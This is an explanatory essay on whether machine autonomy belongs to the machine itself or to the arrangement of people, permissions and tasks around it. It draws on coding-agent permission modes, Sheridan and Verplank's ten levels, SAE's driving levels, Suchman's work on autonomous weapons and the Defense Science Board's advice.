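# Machine autonomy: a property of the system or of the arrangement of people and machines around it?

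## What it means to call a machine autonomous

Machine autonomy is the degree to which a machine acts without human direction or intervention. Engineers apply the term to undersea robots, planetary rovers, cars and, more recently, programs that write other programs. They roughly agree on what the word means but disagree about what autonomy is a property of. On one view, it belongs to a machine much as horsepower belongs to an engine. On another, it exists only within the arrangement of people, tools, permissions, rules, infrastructure and tasks among which a machine works, and a machine considered by itself has no particular degree of it.

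Suppose there are two identical copies of a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text and computer code to produce both. They work on the same code with the same tools. One, the supervised copy, cannot run a command until a programmer approves it. The other, the overnight copy, receives its task in the evening and works until morning with nobody watching. Are the two equally autonomous?

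It is easy to argue that the two copies are equally autonomous, because each can do whatever the other can. If the programmer had swapped their places at the start, the overnight copy would have waited for approvals and the supervised copy would have worked through the night. It seems odd that a machine should gain autonomy because somebody left the room. But it is just as easy to argue that the overnight copy is more autonomous, because by morning it has run every command it chose, while the supervised copy has run only the commands a person approved and has done nothing since that person went home.

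Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, offers both ways of working. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*, the software stops for the user's approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model reviews the actions instead. The user can switch between the two modes during a session with a single key combination. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, has similar settings. Some firms leave such systems running overnight. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes research agents at the company Nuro that return finished changes by morning for people to review.

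Both copies are language-model agents, meaning language models with tools that let them take actions such as running code or sending messages. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use these systems, uses much the same definition, but the field has no standard one. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition with Anthropic's. OpenAI defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which the language model directs its own processes and use of tools. Read strictly, OpenAI's definition might exclude the supervised copy, which completes nothing independently. Anthropic's would probably include it, because the copy still decides its own next step.

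### The test of exact copies

Philosophers distinguish a thing's intrinsic properties, which it has purely because of the way it is, from its extrinsic properties, which it has because of how it relates to the rest of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) gives mass as an example of the first and weight as an example of the second. It also quotes a test from David Lewis, by which any perfect duplicate of a thing shares its intrinsic properties, while duplicates in different surroundings will differ in their extrinsic ones. If autonomy is intrinsic, two identical machines must therefore have the same amount of it, even in different surroundings. Anyone who denies this is treating autonomy as a relational property, one that a thing has only through its relations to other things, people or tasks.

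(The encyclopedia warns against using "relational" as a plain opposite of "intrinsic". Having longer legs than arms consists in a relation, yet a person has that property whatever the surroundings. In the dispute over machines the relations all run outward, to things beyond the machine, so the looser usage does little harm.)

A relational property can change while the thing that has it stays the same. When Socrates died, his wife Xanthippe became a widow without any change in herself. On the relational view, switching a session from Manual to auto mode likewise makes the session more autonomous without changing the model. The parallel is imperfect because auto mode also nudges the model to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so the switch can change what the model attempts as well as what it may do without permission.

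Whether the supervised agent and the overnight agent are copies also depends on what counts as part of the agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as a compound software system that includes one or more models. If the permission setting is part of that system, the two agents are not duplicates, and a person could answer "no" while still holding that autonomy is intrinsic to the agent. But the intrinsic view can't account for differences between programmers in this way, because the programmer who answers the prompts is not part of the software. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands, but a copy supervised by someone who approves everything by reflex is under much less direction than an identical copy, with identical settings, supervised by someone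 who reads each command.

Autonomy can be relational and still depend partly on the machine. Weight is extrinsic, but it is the product *W* = *mg* of the body's mass *m* and the local gravitational acceleration *g*, so a body with more mass outweighs one with less on both the Earth and the Moon. Autonomy might work the same way, with the model supplying one factor and the arrangement the other, and engineers could then rank models by what they contribute. But autonomy might not separate into factors like this. One model may need less help than another on a familiar project and more on an unfamiliar one, and then no single ranking would hold across arrangements. Only evidence can settle which account is closer to the truth.

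### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

Part of the trouble is that the word has two everyday senses. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, an essay by researchers on how people and machines work together, pull them apart. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to manage a task without help; French speakers use *autonome* in this sense of a person who can live independently. Self-directedness is a machine's freedom from outside control while it works, the sense in which a province may be an autonomous region. (Moral philosophers have a further sense, the capacity to impose the moral law on oneself, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* calls moral autonomy. A coding agent need not have it for the question about the copies to arise.)

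A machine can be self-sufficient without being self-directed, and vice versa. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more on their own than NASA let them. Failure would have been very expensive, and NASA did not fully trust the rovers' more advanced abilities, so a sizeable team of engineers managed them closely. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. They call the opposite mistake, letting a machine run freely in a situation it cannot handle, over-trust.

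The two copies are equally self-sufficient but differ in self-directedness. People who answer "yes" are thinking of self-sufficiency, and people who answer "no" are thinking of self-directedness. If they disagreed about nothing else, the dispute would be only about words, and using a separate word for each property would end it.

Self-sufficiency may depend on a machine's surroundings as well as on the machine. Bradshaw and colleagues point out that a household thermostat does its job without help but was not designed to serve as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. No machine or person is competent at every task in every situation. Identical copies of a system perform alike when they work on the same code, but if one is given a different project, it may need help where the other does not. Someone who thinks autonomy is intrinsic to the machine can fairly reply that the copies still have the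 same conditional abilities: both would succeed at the same tasks and fail at the same ones, wherever they were. A critic can answer that people never observe these abilities directly, only how a machine performs in a particular arrangement, after somebody has chosen the task, supplied the tools and decided what counts as success.

Calling a machine self-directed also raises the question of whose control it is free from, and over what. *Founding Autonomy* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2004) defines an agent as autonomous from its environment or from other agents with respect to a particular goal and a resource that it needs; otherwise it depends on them. *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (Castelfranchi, 1995) separates executive autonomy, roughly a say over means, from motivational autonomy, a say over goals. The overnight copy has considerable executive autonomy but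 very little motivational autonomy, since a programmer set its task. If it runs in auto mode, it is also subject to review, because another model, though no person, checks its commands before they run and can block them.

### Capability and automation

Capability is what a machine can do when it is allowed to and conditions suit it. The copies have the same capability, but the supervised copy shows that a capable machine can have little autonomy. Feng and colleagues use the same case, a capable agent that must consult its user before each action. They also describe a highly autonomous agent that can do very little. Its only tool is a calculator, and it works through large numbers of sums in the background of an application without supervision.

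Automation means giving a machine a task that people used to do. Both copies automate programming work, so automation alone does not distinguish them. Some writers reserve "autonomous" for more sophisticated kinds of automation. *Autonomy* reports the AI researcher Luc Steels's view that an autonomous system must be automatic and must also be able to form and adapt its behaviour while it operates. By that standard, most robots are only automatic, because their designers still control them.

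In the opening chapter of the NATO volume *Autonomous Systems* (Williams and Scharre, 2015), the defence analyst Paul Scharre thinks people use "autonomy" for three separate things: the relationship of command between person and machine, the sophistication of the machine's decisions, and the task the machine takes over. These vary independently. A land mine and a toaster both work by simple mechanical switches, and neither involves a person once activated, but their tasks carry very different risks. A driverless car finds its own way to a destination a passenger has chosen. Scharre concludes that it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task. In his terms, the supervised copy and the overnight copy differ only in the relationship of command.

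Published definitions of autonomy tend to imply an answer to whether the two copies are equally autonomous, often through a single word. Scharre's simplest definition is the *ability* of a machine to perform a task without human input, and Lassiter and Bent speak of an agent's *capacity* to operate without external guidance. The copies have the same abilities and capacities, so they are equally autonomous under either definition. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, which gives the overnight copy more. The overnight copy also has more under Anthropic's study, which describes autonomy as something that emerges in a deployment (one particular use of a model, with given users, permissions and tasks) rather than a fixed property of the model. The preface to the NATO volume combines the two views, calling autonomy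 a capability of a system and adding that the capability exists in a complex arrangement of organisations, policies, guidance and human control.

### Why the answer matters

A forecaster who wants to know how independently machines will act next year needs different evidence depending on whether autonomy is intrinsic or relational. If it is intrinsic, tests on a model before its release should reveal it, and the result should hold wherever the model is used. If it is relational, such tests provide at most part of the evidence, and the forecaster also needs to know what permissions people grant and how closely they watch. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its subscription plans. The change allowed many sessions to run with less human intervention than before, but it required no new model, so a forecaster who tracked only models'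 abilities would have missed it.

Regulators face the same choice. They can regulate an intrinsic property by applying rules to the developer once, before the model goes on sale. To regulate a relational property, they have to apply rules to whoever sets the permissions and assigns the work, and may need to do so again whenever those change. A rule that treats the two copies alike will either burden the supervised copy because of risks that a programmer is already checking or let the overnight copy run without a check it needs.

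Researchers take four positions on what machine autonomy is. The oldest treats it as a level on a scale of how a task is divided between person and machine. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, made for undersea work by remote control, through the SAE levels of driving automation to recent levels for AI agents. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman places autonomy in the arrangement of people and machines, as the title of Suchman and Thimm's interview, *There is no such thing as a machine that acts outside of relations with humans* (2024), makes clear. Steels and others locate autonomy in the machine itself, in its capacity to form its own behaviour or generate its own goals, so they must count the two copies as equally autonomous. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a setting that developers can choose without changing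 the agent's capabilities or surroundings.

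## How scales of automation divide a task between person and machine

A level of automation is a step on an ordered scale that divides a task between a person and a machine. At the lowest step the person does all or nearly all of the work, and at the highest the machine does. The two best-known scales are the ten levels that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978 for undersea vehicles and the six that SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, publishes for driving. Both have served as templates for newer scales for language-model agents. As worded, both scales describe who does which part of a job, though people often treat them as grades for machines.

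### The case for levels

Designers used to assign each task entirely to the person or to the machine. Endsley and Kaber, in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), discuss intermediate levels as an alternative. These leave part of the task to the operator, in the hope that the operator will stay involved and know what is going on when the machine fails. Experiments need to test whether this works, but defined levels let researchers state the options precisely enough to compare them. For example, a scale can distinguish a plant control system that acts unless the operator objects from an otherwise identical one that waits for the operator to agree, a small difference that may matter.

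Levels also give engineers and non-engineers a shared vocabulary. SAE International's *Automated driving*, an early summary of its driving standard, J3016, offered terms meant to be useful in law, the media and public debate as well as in engineering. The US Department of Transportation adopted the six levels in its policy on automated vehicles, and the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking called J3016 the de facto global standard. According to a review of the standard's first ten years, *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), it first established common terms for the technology and later recognised the human roles in driving automation.

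Perhaps the best argument for levels is that people can use them to learn what they have to do. On a motorway, a driver using a Level 2 feature must watch the road throughout and correct the system's mistakes, while a driver using a Level 3 feature may look away until the car signals for help. Both features steer the car and keep its distance from the traffic ahead, and the two cars may move in exactly the same way for miles. Drivers therefore have to be told which rule applies, because they cannot learn it by watching the car.

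China is writing such statements into binding rules. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) reports that the country has released its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. According to Economic Information Daily's *适用于L3级和L4级 自动驾驶系统安全要求国标发布* (2026), the standard is due to take effect in July 2027. It will require manufacturers to tell users a system's level, its limits and how the user's role changes. Level 3 systems must also monitor whether the driver can take over.

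### Ten levels for undersea vehicles

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Sheridan and Verplank of MIT's Man-Machine Systems Laboratory reviewed how people control undersea vehicles from a distance, especially the vehicles' sensors and mechanical arms. A teleoperator is a machine that lets a person see and act in a place too remote or dangerous to enter. Commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at an alarming rate, which was a good reason to send machines instead. But the machines were clumsy, the water was often too murky for cameras, and nobody yet knew how to build a robot that could do varied underwater work alone.

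The laboratory's answer was supervisory control, in which a computer acts by itself for short periods while a person monitors it, reprograms it or takes over. One of its experimental systems could remove a nut from a bolt. The operator guided the arm to the nut, recorded the position and entered a short program to grip the nut, turn it and pull, then turn it again if it did not come off. When the operator pressed a button, the computer ran the program and returned control once the nut came free. The operator could interrupt at any moment by pulling on the control stick. Each step can be assigned to the operator or the computer, even though it would be hard to say how autonomous the arm was.

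Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels classify the ways an operator and a computer can divide one elementary decision. People now usually quote a shorter version of the list, printed 22 years later in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The table below paraphrases both.

| Level | Sheridan and Verplank, 1978 | Parasuraman and colleagues, 2000 |
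| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out. | The computer gives no help, and the person takes every decision and action. |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options. | The computer offers a full set of options. |
| 3 | The computer helps work out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow. | The computer narrows the options to a few. |
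| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out. | The computer suggests one option. |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it. | The computer gives the person a limited time to veto the action before carrying it out. |
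| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did. | The computer acts, then always informs the person. |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person what it did only if asked. | The computer acts, and informs the person only if asked. |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person what it did only if it decides the person should know. | The computer acts, and informs the person only if it decides to. |
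| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, does it if so, and tells the person only if it decides the person should know. | The computer decides everything and acts autonomously, ignoring the person. |

In the original 1978 table, Sheridan and Verplank headed the column of sentences "description of interaction" and set two more columns beside it, one for the human's functions and one for the computer's. Arrows between these two columns show how the decision passes back and forth. At level 5, for instance, the computer finds the options and selects one, the person approves the selection, and the computer then starts the action.

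The short list has no second column and no arrows. The computer is the subject of every line, and level 10 is at the top, marked "high", with level 1 at the bottom, marked "low". In 1978 even level 1 involved a computer, because an operator on a ship cannot turn a bolt on the seabed by hand. In the short list, level 1 is a person working without help. The 1978 level 10 also let the computer decide whether the job needed doing. The new level 10 replaces that decision with "ignoring the human" and adds the word "autonomously". Someone who saw only the short list might easily take it for a scale of how advanced a computer is.

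The short list still describes an interaction. Levels 5 to 8 make no sense without a person to approve, veto or ask. From level 7 to level 9, the computer does the same work on the task and only its reporting changes. A designer could raise a system from level 7 to level 8 without making the machine any more skilful, by switching off its automatic reports and leaving a log for anyone who asked.

The two copies of a coding agent also have different levels, 5 for the supervised copy and about 7 for the overnight copy, which reports its work only afterwards. Both copies use the same underlying model, so the levels cannot describe an intrinsic property of the model. The supervised copy is at level 5 whether the programmer reads the commands or approves them by reflex, because the scale records the person's role in the decision and not how well the person performs it.

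### Four stages, each with its own level

Because a job usually involves more than choosing an action, Parasuraman and colleagues divided the work that machines can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system has four levels of automation instead of one overall score. The list of ten levels applies chiefly to the third stage.

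Recovering a lost instrument from the seabed is the kind of task Sheridan and Verplank had in mind. The details of this example are invented.

1. *Acquiring information.* The vehicle sweeps the area with sonar, following a search pattern without an operator's help. Automation at this stage is high.
2. *Analysing information.* Software compares the echoes with the shape of the instrument and marks the 12 most likely matches. The operator can still call up the raw sonar picture, so automation is fairly high but not complete.
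3. *Deciding.* The software proposes which match to visit first, and the vehicle sets off only when the operator agrees. This is level 5 on the list of ten.
4. *Acting.* On arrival the operator steers the mechanical arm by hand and closes the gripper. Automation is low.

Suppose that a second vehicle reverses this arrangement. Its operator aims the sonar, interprets the echoes and picks the target, and then the arm retrieves the object by itself. The first vehicle does more at the start of the job and the second does more at the end, but the model has no rule for adding up the stages. It may therefore be unclear which of two machines is more automated, even when they do the same task.

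The stages also affect one another. The first operator has the final say over where the vehicle goes, but chooses from 12 echoes the software has selected. If the software discards the right echo at the second stage, the operator may never think to look for it, and a veto at the third stage cannot correct the error. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing it, and can impose new demands for coordination. The operator of the first vehicle spends less time watching sonar but must now judge when to trust the list.

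They therefore advise designers to ask first how a proposed level of automation at each stage would affect the human operator's performance, and then to consider how reliable the automation is and how harmful a wrong decision would be. They do not assume that a higher level is better. If the instrument is fragile, for example, its owners may want to have a person control the gripper even when the arm can work alone.

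### SAE's levels of driving automation

In 2013 the German Federal Highway Research Institute published a set of levels in a study of the legal consequences of vehicle automation. SAE's task force largely adopted them for the SAE scale, which first appeared in J3016 in January 2014, and added a sixth level at the top. The definitions below come from the April 2021 edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which SAE wrote jointly with the International Organization for Standardization.

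SAE's levels of driving automation depend on three terms. The *dynamic driving task* is everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic, including steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It excludes decisions about where and when to travel, which belong to the user even at Level 5. The *fallback* is the response when the system fails or is about to leave the conditions it can handle. A person or the system must then either continue driving or bring the vehicle to a safe stop, which SAE calls a minimal risk condition. The *operational design domain* is the set of roads, weather, speeds, times of day and other conditions in which an automated driving feature is designed to work. One feature might operate only on motorways in slow traffic and fair weather, another only on a military base in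 daylight at up to 25 miles per hour.

| Level | Name in the 2021 edition | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
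| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | User who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

A manufacturer can find a feature's level by asking what the system does. A system that handles either steering or speed is at Level 1, and one that handles both together is at Level 2. At Level 3 the system also watches the road and responds to events, so it performs the whole dynamic driving task, but a person must be ready to take over. It keeps driving for at least several seconds after asking that person to intervene. At Level 4 the system also handles the fallback, so no one has to be ready to take over. If a component fails, it might turn on the hazard lights, pull onto the shoulder and summon help while the passengers sleep. A Level 5 system is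 no longer limited to certain conditions and can drive in any that a typically skilled human driver could reasonably handle, though it may still have to wait out a blizzard.

SAE International excludes automatic emergency braking from the scale, although it is automatic and may save a driver's life, because it acts only for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged. A feature gets a level above 0 for taking over some of the driver's work on a continuing basis.

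### What a driving level belongs to

SAE assigns levels to features, and the level at any moment is that of the feature in use. One car may offer adaptive cruise control at Level 1, motorway assistance at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and automated valet parking at Level 4, all using much of the same hardware and software. When the driver switches everything off, the car is at Level 0. It can therefore pass through several levels in one trip without any change to its equipment. SAE recommends describing such a car as *equipped* with a system of a given level, or as *operated* by one while the system is running. However, a vehicle built only for driverless operation has in effect the same level as its driving feature, since it normally cannot be used any other way.

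Levels also depend on what the manufacturer intends. According to SAE International, the manufacturer assigns them because no complete set of tests could establish a feature's level. The manufacturer decides what the system should do and what it expects of the user, and the roles follow from the design and the instructions. Misconduct does not change these roles, so a person who falls asleep in the driver's seat while a Level 3 feature is running still has, by definition, the role of the user who is ready to take over. Likewise, a prototype designed for Level 4 stays at Level 4 while a test driver supervises it.

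The SAE level reflects how the manufacturer plans to divide the work between person and machine, and the real division on a particular day may be different. The level does not seem to be intrinsic to the car, because two physically identical cars could have different levels if one manufacturer told drivers to supervise constantly and another told them they need not. It does not follow the car's actual circumstances very closely either. The prototype with an alert test driver and an exact copy with nobody on board are both at Level 4, although the empty car has more autonomy because it has no person ready to correct its mistakes.

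Outside help does not necessarily change a driving feature's level of automation. In remote assistance, a remote person advises a driverless vehicle without steering it. SAE International gives the example of a car that stops because an object in its lane looks too big to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The feature remains at Level 4 because the system still does all the driving. If the system sometimes relied on a remote person to perform the fallback, the feature would be at Level 3.

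SAE International, which publishes the most widely cited scale of vehicle autonomy, avoids the word "autonomous" partly because of this kind of dependence. The word obscures whether a vehicle needs to communicate or cooperate with others to do its job, and SAE would call a vehicle that does "cooperative" instead. SAE also says that even the most advanced driving systems obey their users' commands and so do not govern themselves.

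SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), a new edition published in September, keeps the six levels, still attaches them to features in use and still defines them by roles, but it changes their short descriptions. Level 2 was "partial" automation, and its description now mentions continual supervision by the driver. Level 4 was "high" automation, and is now described as automated driving under defined conditions in which nobody needs to drive to mitigate risk. The new wording replaces terms for an amount of automation with terms for what a person must do, although SAE International warns that these descriptions are not the definitions.

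### Reading the ladder as a measure of the machine

As worded, both scales describe a relation between person and machine. Sheridan and Verplank described interactions, and SAE International calls the roles of user and system "in relation to each other" central to its taxonomy. Either scale describes an intrinsic property only if a reader treats the level as a measure of the machine, so that a higher number means a more capable or more advanced machine.

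SAE describes its levels of driving automation as "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers are labels and do not rank systems by merit or technical sophistication. This slightly overstates the case, because the same document describes a "step-wise progression" through the levels, and each step from Level 1 to Level 4 does give the system another part of the work. The levels are therefore ordered by the system's share of the driving. The difficulty of that share depends on the operational design domain, which SAE treats as a separate dimension. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades on enclosed tracks where little can go wrong. A Level 3 feature that handles mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads needs much better technology, even though its level is lower.

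SAE's own publicity has encouraged the mistake. SAE International's *SAE updates J3016 automated driving graphic* (2019), which announced a chart for consumers, called Level 5 "full vehicle autonomy" and presented the standard as a reference for the capabilities of automated vehicles. The American National Standards Institute's blog describes the degree of automation as rising "on a gradient" from level to level. Journalists tend to assign the level to the car, as Božović (2026) does in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation...*, an explainer for the technology site Engadget. Calling a driverless taxi a Level 4 car is close to what SAE permits for vehicles built to run without drivers. But the headline also includes a question about what reaching Level 5 would require, as if Level 5 were the next step for the car.

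The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, in a 2020 paper on the website STS Roundtable, argues that the ten levels imply that full automation is the goal, and that the four stages do not change this message. He objects that a single dimension cannot represent a machine that is both highly automated and under close human control. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had already complained in 2012 that levels draw attention to the computer and away from its work with people. Sheridan himself seems to have been uneasy, since Shneiderman quotes him as remarking in 2000 that the published levels had been "taken more seriously than were expected".

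Shneiderman's criticism applies more to the short list, which runs from "low" to "high", than to the texts around it. The 1978 table has a separate column for the human. Under the four-stage model, designers should choose each level by its effects on people, and some of those levels will be low.

The machine does matter to these scales. SAE International defines an automated driving system as hardware and software *capable* of performing the whole dynamic driving task, and a car is unsafe if its manufacturer assigns the fallback to a system that can't perform it. SAE also lets a feature keep its Level 5 status if only the law prevents it from crossing into Canada. Somebody who believes that autonomy is intrinsic could cite such clauses as evidence that the levels rest on what a machine can do, but SAE describes the elements of each level as minimum capabilities, not maximum ones. A Level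 4 system must be able to handle the fallback within its domain, while a Level 2 system may be able to do far more than its manufacturer lets it do, as NASA's early Mars rovers could.

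## The claim that autonomy belongs to an arrangement of people and machines

Suchman (2016), in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, and the Defense Science Board, in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), both concluded that a machine does not have autonomy by itself. They agreed on this although Suchman argued that governments should prohibit lethal autonomous weapons and the board urged the Pentagon to use more autonomy than it did. Suchman reached this view by studying how people follow plans and rules, and the board by reviewing the armed forces' experience with unmanned vehicles.

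### What plans and rules leave open

When Suchman was a researcher at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, many people in computing treated signal processing as a model of human thought and social life. *Talk with Machines, Redux* (Suchman, 2021) traces this habit to Claude Shannon's 1949 mathematical theory of communication. Suchman instead started with how people make sense of one another's actions, and set out the resulting argument in the 1987 book *Plans and Situated Actions*.

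Suppose a doctor tells a night nurse to call if a patient gets worse. The doctor has to give this instruction without knowing how the patient's condition will change. At three in the morning, the patient is paler but breathing more easily. The instruction doesn't settle whether this counts as worse, so the nurse has to decide.

The doctor could add a more exact rule, such as to call if the patient's temperature passes 39 degrees. But then the nurse has to decide whether to trust a high reading from a patient who has just drunk hot tea, and a rule about tea would raise questions of its own. Every rule assumes certain conditions, and somebody has to judge whether the situation meets them. Suchman concludes that people can act on rules only because they bring abilities that the rules cannot fully specify.

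She does not regard this as a defect. An instruction has to be somewhat vague to cover cases its author never imagined, and this "strategic vagueness" makes it more useful to competent people. Even rules that look exact need skilled users. In *Agencies in Technology Design*, Suchman describes Charles Goodwin's study of archaeologists who record soil colour with a standard chart. They wet a trowel of dirt and hold it behind holes cut in the chart, but the dirt never quite matches the printed colours, so choosing one takes a trained eye.

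A programmer who leaves a coding agent to work overnight is in much the same position as the doctor. An instruction to fix a login fault does not settle whether the agent may rewrite a file that other programs use. The supervised copy's programmer can answer such questions as they come up, but the overnight copy has to answer them itself. Following Suchman's argument, one way to understand an agent's autonomy is as the share of these questions that it answers without a person. That share depends on the model, but also on how the programmer worded the task and who is there to ask.

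### Suchman's paper for the UN weapons talks

In April 2016, experts met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, to discuss lethal autonomous weapons. Suchman wrote her paper for a panel on how to define them. She adopted a definition already in use at the UN, which covers robotic weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. She limited her argument to human targets.

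The laws of war require attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians, but they do not define a civilian precisely enough for a programmer to write a program that recognizes one. The 1949 Geneva Convention calls for common sense, and a 1977 protocol essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. Combatants often fight without uniforms and work hard to defeat their opponents' assumptions about them. A soldier can still apply an incomplete rule by reading the situation. Suchman argues that a machine can direct itself only if its designers specify unambiguously the conditions for each action, which she considers impossible for a battlefield.

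She also doubts that testing would help much. In the 1980s the computer scientist David Parnas criticised the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned American shield against nuclear missiles, on similar grounds. Simulations can show that software meets its specification. But only repeated trials in realistic conditions, or experience of the system in use, can show that the specification suits those conditions, and nobody could rehearse a nuclear attack.

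Much of Suchman's reasoning about machines assumes that people write the rules that machines follow. But developers train language models on examples, without writing out a condition for each action. A coding agent told not to delete anything important can often tell which files are important without being given a definition. Two of her claims therefore do not hold for all machines: that a machine can direct itself only under unambiguous conditions set by its designers, and that designers must translate a category into explicit code before a machine can apply it.

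Suchman anticipated part of this reply in a footnote, where she says that machine learning does not solve the problem because learning programs still rely on specified data formats and cannot take in an open-ended range of inputs. Language models also have fixed input formats, but people can describe almost any situation in text, so the restriction is now loose.

Other parts of her case do not depend on how engineers build the machine. Enemies can also learn to fool a trained system. Parnas's point about testing applies at least as strongly to software whose rules nobody wrote down, and faster weapons still leave people less time to assess the situation. We now need trials to find out whether a machine can tell a fighter from a farmer reliably enough, because arguments about the nature of rules cannot settle this in advance.

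In a final note, Suchman writes that autonomy is best understood as "a capacity enabled by particular configurations of people and technologies", not as an individual capacity of a human or a machine. Different configurations make different actions possible, and the important question is whether each one lets people remain responsible for what happens. Diplomats express this concern with the phrase "meaningful human control".

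The claim that autonomy is relational does not require machines to have poor judgement. A weapon that applied the laws of war as well as a good soldier would still depend on people for its mission, its information and its permission to fire. The relational claim therefore does not need the claims about hand-written rules. Nor do they support it, because even if a machine needed explicit rules, any autonomy it had could still be an intrinsic property.

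Suchman's answers to a diplomat's questions, printed as an appendix, complicate her position. She accepts that people can assess degrees of automation, but calls autonomy "a discrete system indicator rather than a matter of level or degree". A weapon becomes autonomous when human control is no longer a built-in requirement of its target selection. By this test, the overnight copy of the coding agent is autonomous and the supervised copy is not autonomous at all. If "built-in" refers to the weapon's design, the test would classify two identical weapons the same way even if one crew checked every target and the other checked none. That fits poorly with the idea that autonomy belongs to the whole configuration.

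### Suchman's broader versions of the claim

*Human–machine autonomies* (2016), a chapter by Suchman and Jutta Weber, traces ideas of autonomy through cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, and behaviour-based robotics, which builds robots around direct responses to their surroundings. They argue that researchers in both fields challenged the old picture of the self-contained individual who thinks and then acts, but partly restored it when they designed supposedly autonomous machines.

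The Geographical Imaginations blog post *Crossing the line* reproduces the opening of a draft of the chapter. In it, Suchman and Weber propose that people stop treating autonomy as inherent in things. They see it as an effect of what people say about machines and do with them, so that it is "always enacted within" a particular configuration of people and machines.

The same post includes a newspaper report of a missile test that suits their argument. A bomber launched an experimental anti-ship missile off southern California, and the bomber's pilots directed it at first. Halfway to its destination, the missile cut off communication with them, selected one of three ships and struck it. It was the same missile throughout the flight, but it had more freedom from human direction in the second half. The Pentagon called it semi-autonomous, reasoning that people had a sufficient part in its targeting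 decisions. Mark Gubrud, a physicist who campaigns against such weapons, called it artificial intelligence outside human control. They could agree on how the missile flew and still disagree about this, because part of their dispute was over which human decisions to count.

The title of Suchman and Thimm's interview makes the claim most bluntly, denying that any machine acts outside of relations with humans. Suchman has since extended the set of relations, and the subtitle of her chapter in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) proposes expanding the frame of meaningful human control from military operations to democratic governance.

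### The Defense Science Board's advice

Engineers reached a similar position while trying to get better results from their machines. The Defense Science Board set up a task force to find out why the Pentagon was making so little use of autonomy. The task force reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of levels of autonomy and recommended abandoning the levels. It advised designing unmanned vehicles for collaboration between people and machines, "instead of viewing autonomy as an intrinsic property of an unmanned vehicle in isolation".

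One reason is that a vehicle does several things at once. An unmanned aircraft may follow its planned route automatically while an operator controls its camera and a commander decides what to look for, so it operates at more than one level. The division of work also changes between take-off, patrol and landing. Parasuraman and colleagues had already replaced the single level with a separate level for each of four stages of a task. The board goes further and wants designers to track how the division of work varies with the phase of the mission and the rank of the person involved.

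The task force also thought that levels of autonomy had led to bad purchases. Services that used the levels as a development plan bought particular machine functions and neglected the people who would have to work with them. The resulting systems were brittle and needed more staff than promised. For example, planners expected unmanned aircraft to maintain 20 patrols, but demand grew to 85 around-the-clock patrols. It became common for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol, a need that might not be apparent from the aircraft alone.

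Instead of levels, the board proposed examining each design from three angles: which users it serves, from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander; how the work changes over the course of a mission; and what the whole system loses when a machine takes over a function. For instance, a planning program may find the best route for the expected conditions but leave the crew less able to adapt when conditions change. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a Pentagon briefing to industry, repeated the board's definition of autonomy and proposed framework.

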